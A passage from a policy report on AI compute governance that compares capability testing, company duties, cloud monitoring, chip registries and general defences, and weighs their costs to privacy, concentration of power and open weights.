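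### What other rules would no longer need to assume

Regulators could also choose rules that depend on fewer of the four assumptions.

| Approach | What it no longer needs | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by tested capability | A high training cost | Access to the model and tests that reveal the ability |
| Duties on companies | A large training run behind every dangerous model | A short list of responsible developers |
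| Oversight of cloud providers | All the computing in one place | Users who rent their chips |
| Chip registries and location checks | Sites large enough for satellites to find | Concentrated production and devices that owners cannot disable |
| Rules on release | A high training cost | Compliance by every developer able to publish |
| General defences | Any of the four | Time, money and a defence that works |

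The result of a capability test depends on the user the tester has in mind, such as a lone criminal or a state. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Testing also has to wait until a model has been trained. A compute threshold can give notice before training begins, so tests and thresholds work better together than either does alone.

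Duties on a company can cover everything it does, including internal use and cheap improvements made without a new training run. For instance, a company might have to review any product that lets a model reason for much longer. Goemans and colleagues accept that such duties do little about open weights or development spread across many groups, and that they can turn into box-ticking. They would also place duties on outside firms whose tools make a model much more capable, though regulators would struggle to identify those firms among thousands of harmless ones.

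Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognised AI training from these records with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A provider could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Customers could still split their work between providers.

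Misuse of a finished model is harder to spot, because an attacker who rents one server looks like thousands of other customers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in computing combined with an automatic content warning might justify checking selected records, but they doubt that monitoring content at the necessary scale would be legal or affordable.

A registry would record each chip's owner, and a location check would show whether the chip had moved. Meters that count a chip's operations would also make self-reported figures unnecessary. The circuits in one proposed design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use. Over the five and a half years of the faster schedule, a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce the compute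 needed to match a training run of 10²⁶ operations to 2.4 × 10²³, half of what Covenant-72B used. The meters would therefore arrive too late to govern today's level of capability, though they would still help to enforce limits on the largest developers.

General defences are the only approach in the table that works regardless of who has the model. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that governments should worry less about who can obtain a particular model and more about testing power grids, hospitals and government networks as an attacker would. For biology, Goemans and colleagues point to the American plan to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

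### Privacy, concentrated power and openness

If dangerous capability needs fewer chips, governments have to monitor more people to control it. Rules for 100,000-chip clusters affect a few companies. The treaty's limit of 16 chips would affect university departments and small firms, and a rule covering single capable machines would extend to private homes. Some have objected that even identity checks at cloud companies conflict with privacy law. Devices that report only a total or a location would reveal much less than inspections of what customers compute.

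Controls on AI can also concentrate power. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences may favour established companies, which can afford the compliance staff. Barnett's suggestion that small buyers rent chips instead of owning them would make inspection easier but let a few cloud companies decide who gets computing power. Controls also give governments power. Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials "picking the customers" after the government vetted early users of GPT-5.6. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The June order arrived on a Friday afternoon without details of the concern, and customers around the world lost access to both models.

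Such episodes make open weights more attractive to anyone who fears losing access, but limits on publishing weights would remove that option. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a system that switches between models, saying it offers frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".
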